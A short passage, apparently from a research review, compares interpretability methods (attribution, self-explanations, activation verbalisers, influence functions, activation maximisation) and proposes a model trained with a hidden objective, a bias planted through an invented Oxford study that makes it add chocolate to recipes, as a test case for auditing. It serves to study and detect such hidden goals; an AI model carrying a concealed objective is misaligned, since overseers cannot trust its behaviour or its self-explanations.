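Pando tested attribution and self-explanations, CHIVE tested activation verbalisers and self-explanations, and the audits tested verbalisers alongside other internal tools. None of them tested activation maximisation, influence functions or an automatic search for counterfactual explanations, although CHIVE's edits are counterfactuals and provide its correct answers.

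Researchers have tested influence functions separately, for example with invented facts, but the share of documents a method finds can't be compared with accuracy on a decision tree. No published study appears to test all five families on the same models.

The model with the hidden objective would be a good first test case, because its designers know both the behaviour and the training documents that produced it. An influence function should rank the invented Oxford study highly when the model adds chocolate to a recipe, and a truthful self-explanation should mention the bias. Activation maximisation would be harder to include, because someone would first have to find a unit that represents the bias.
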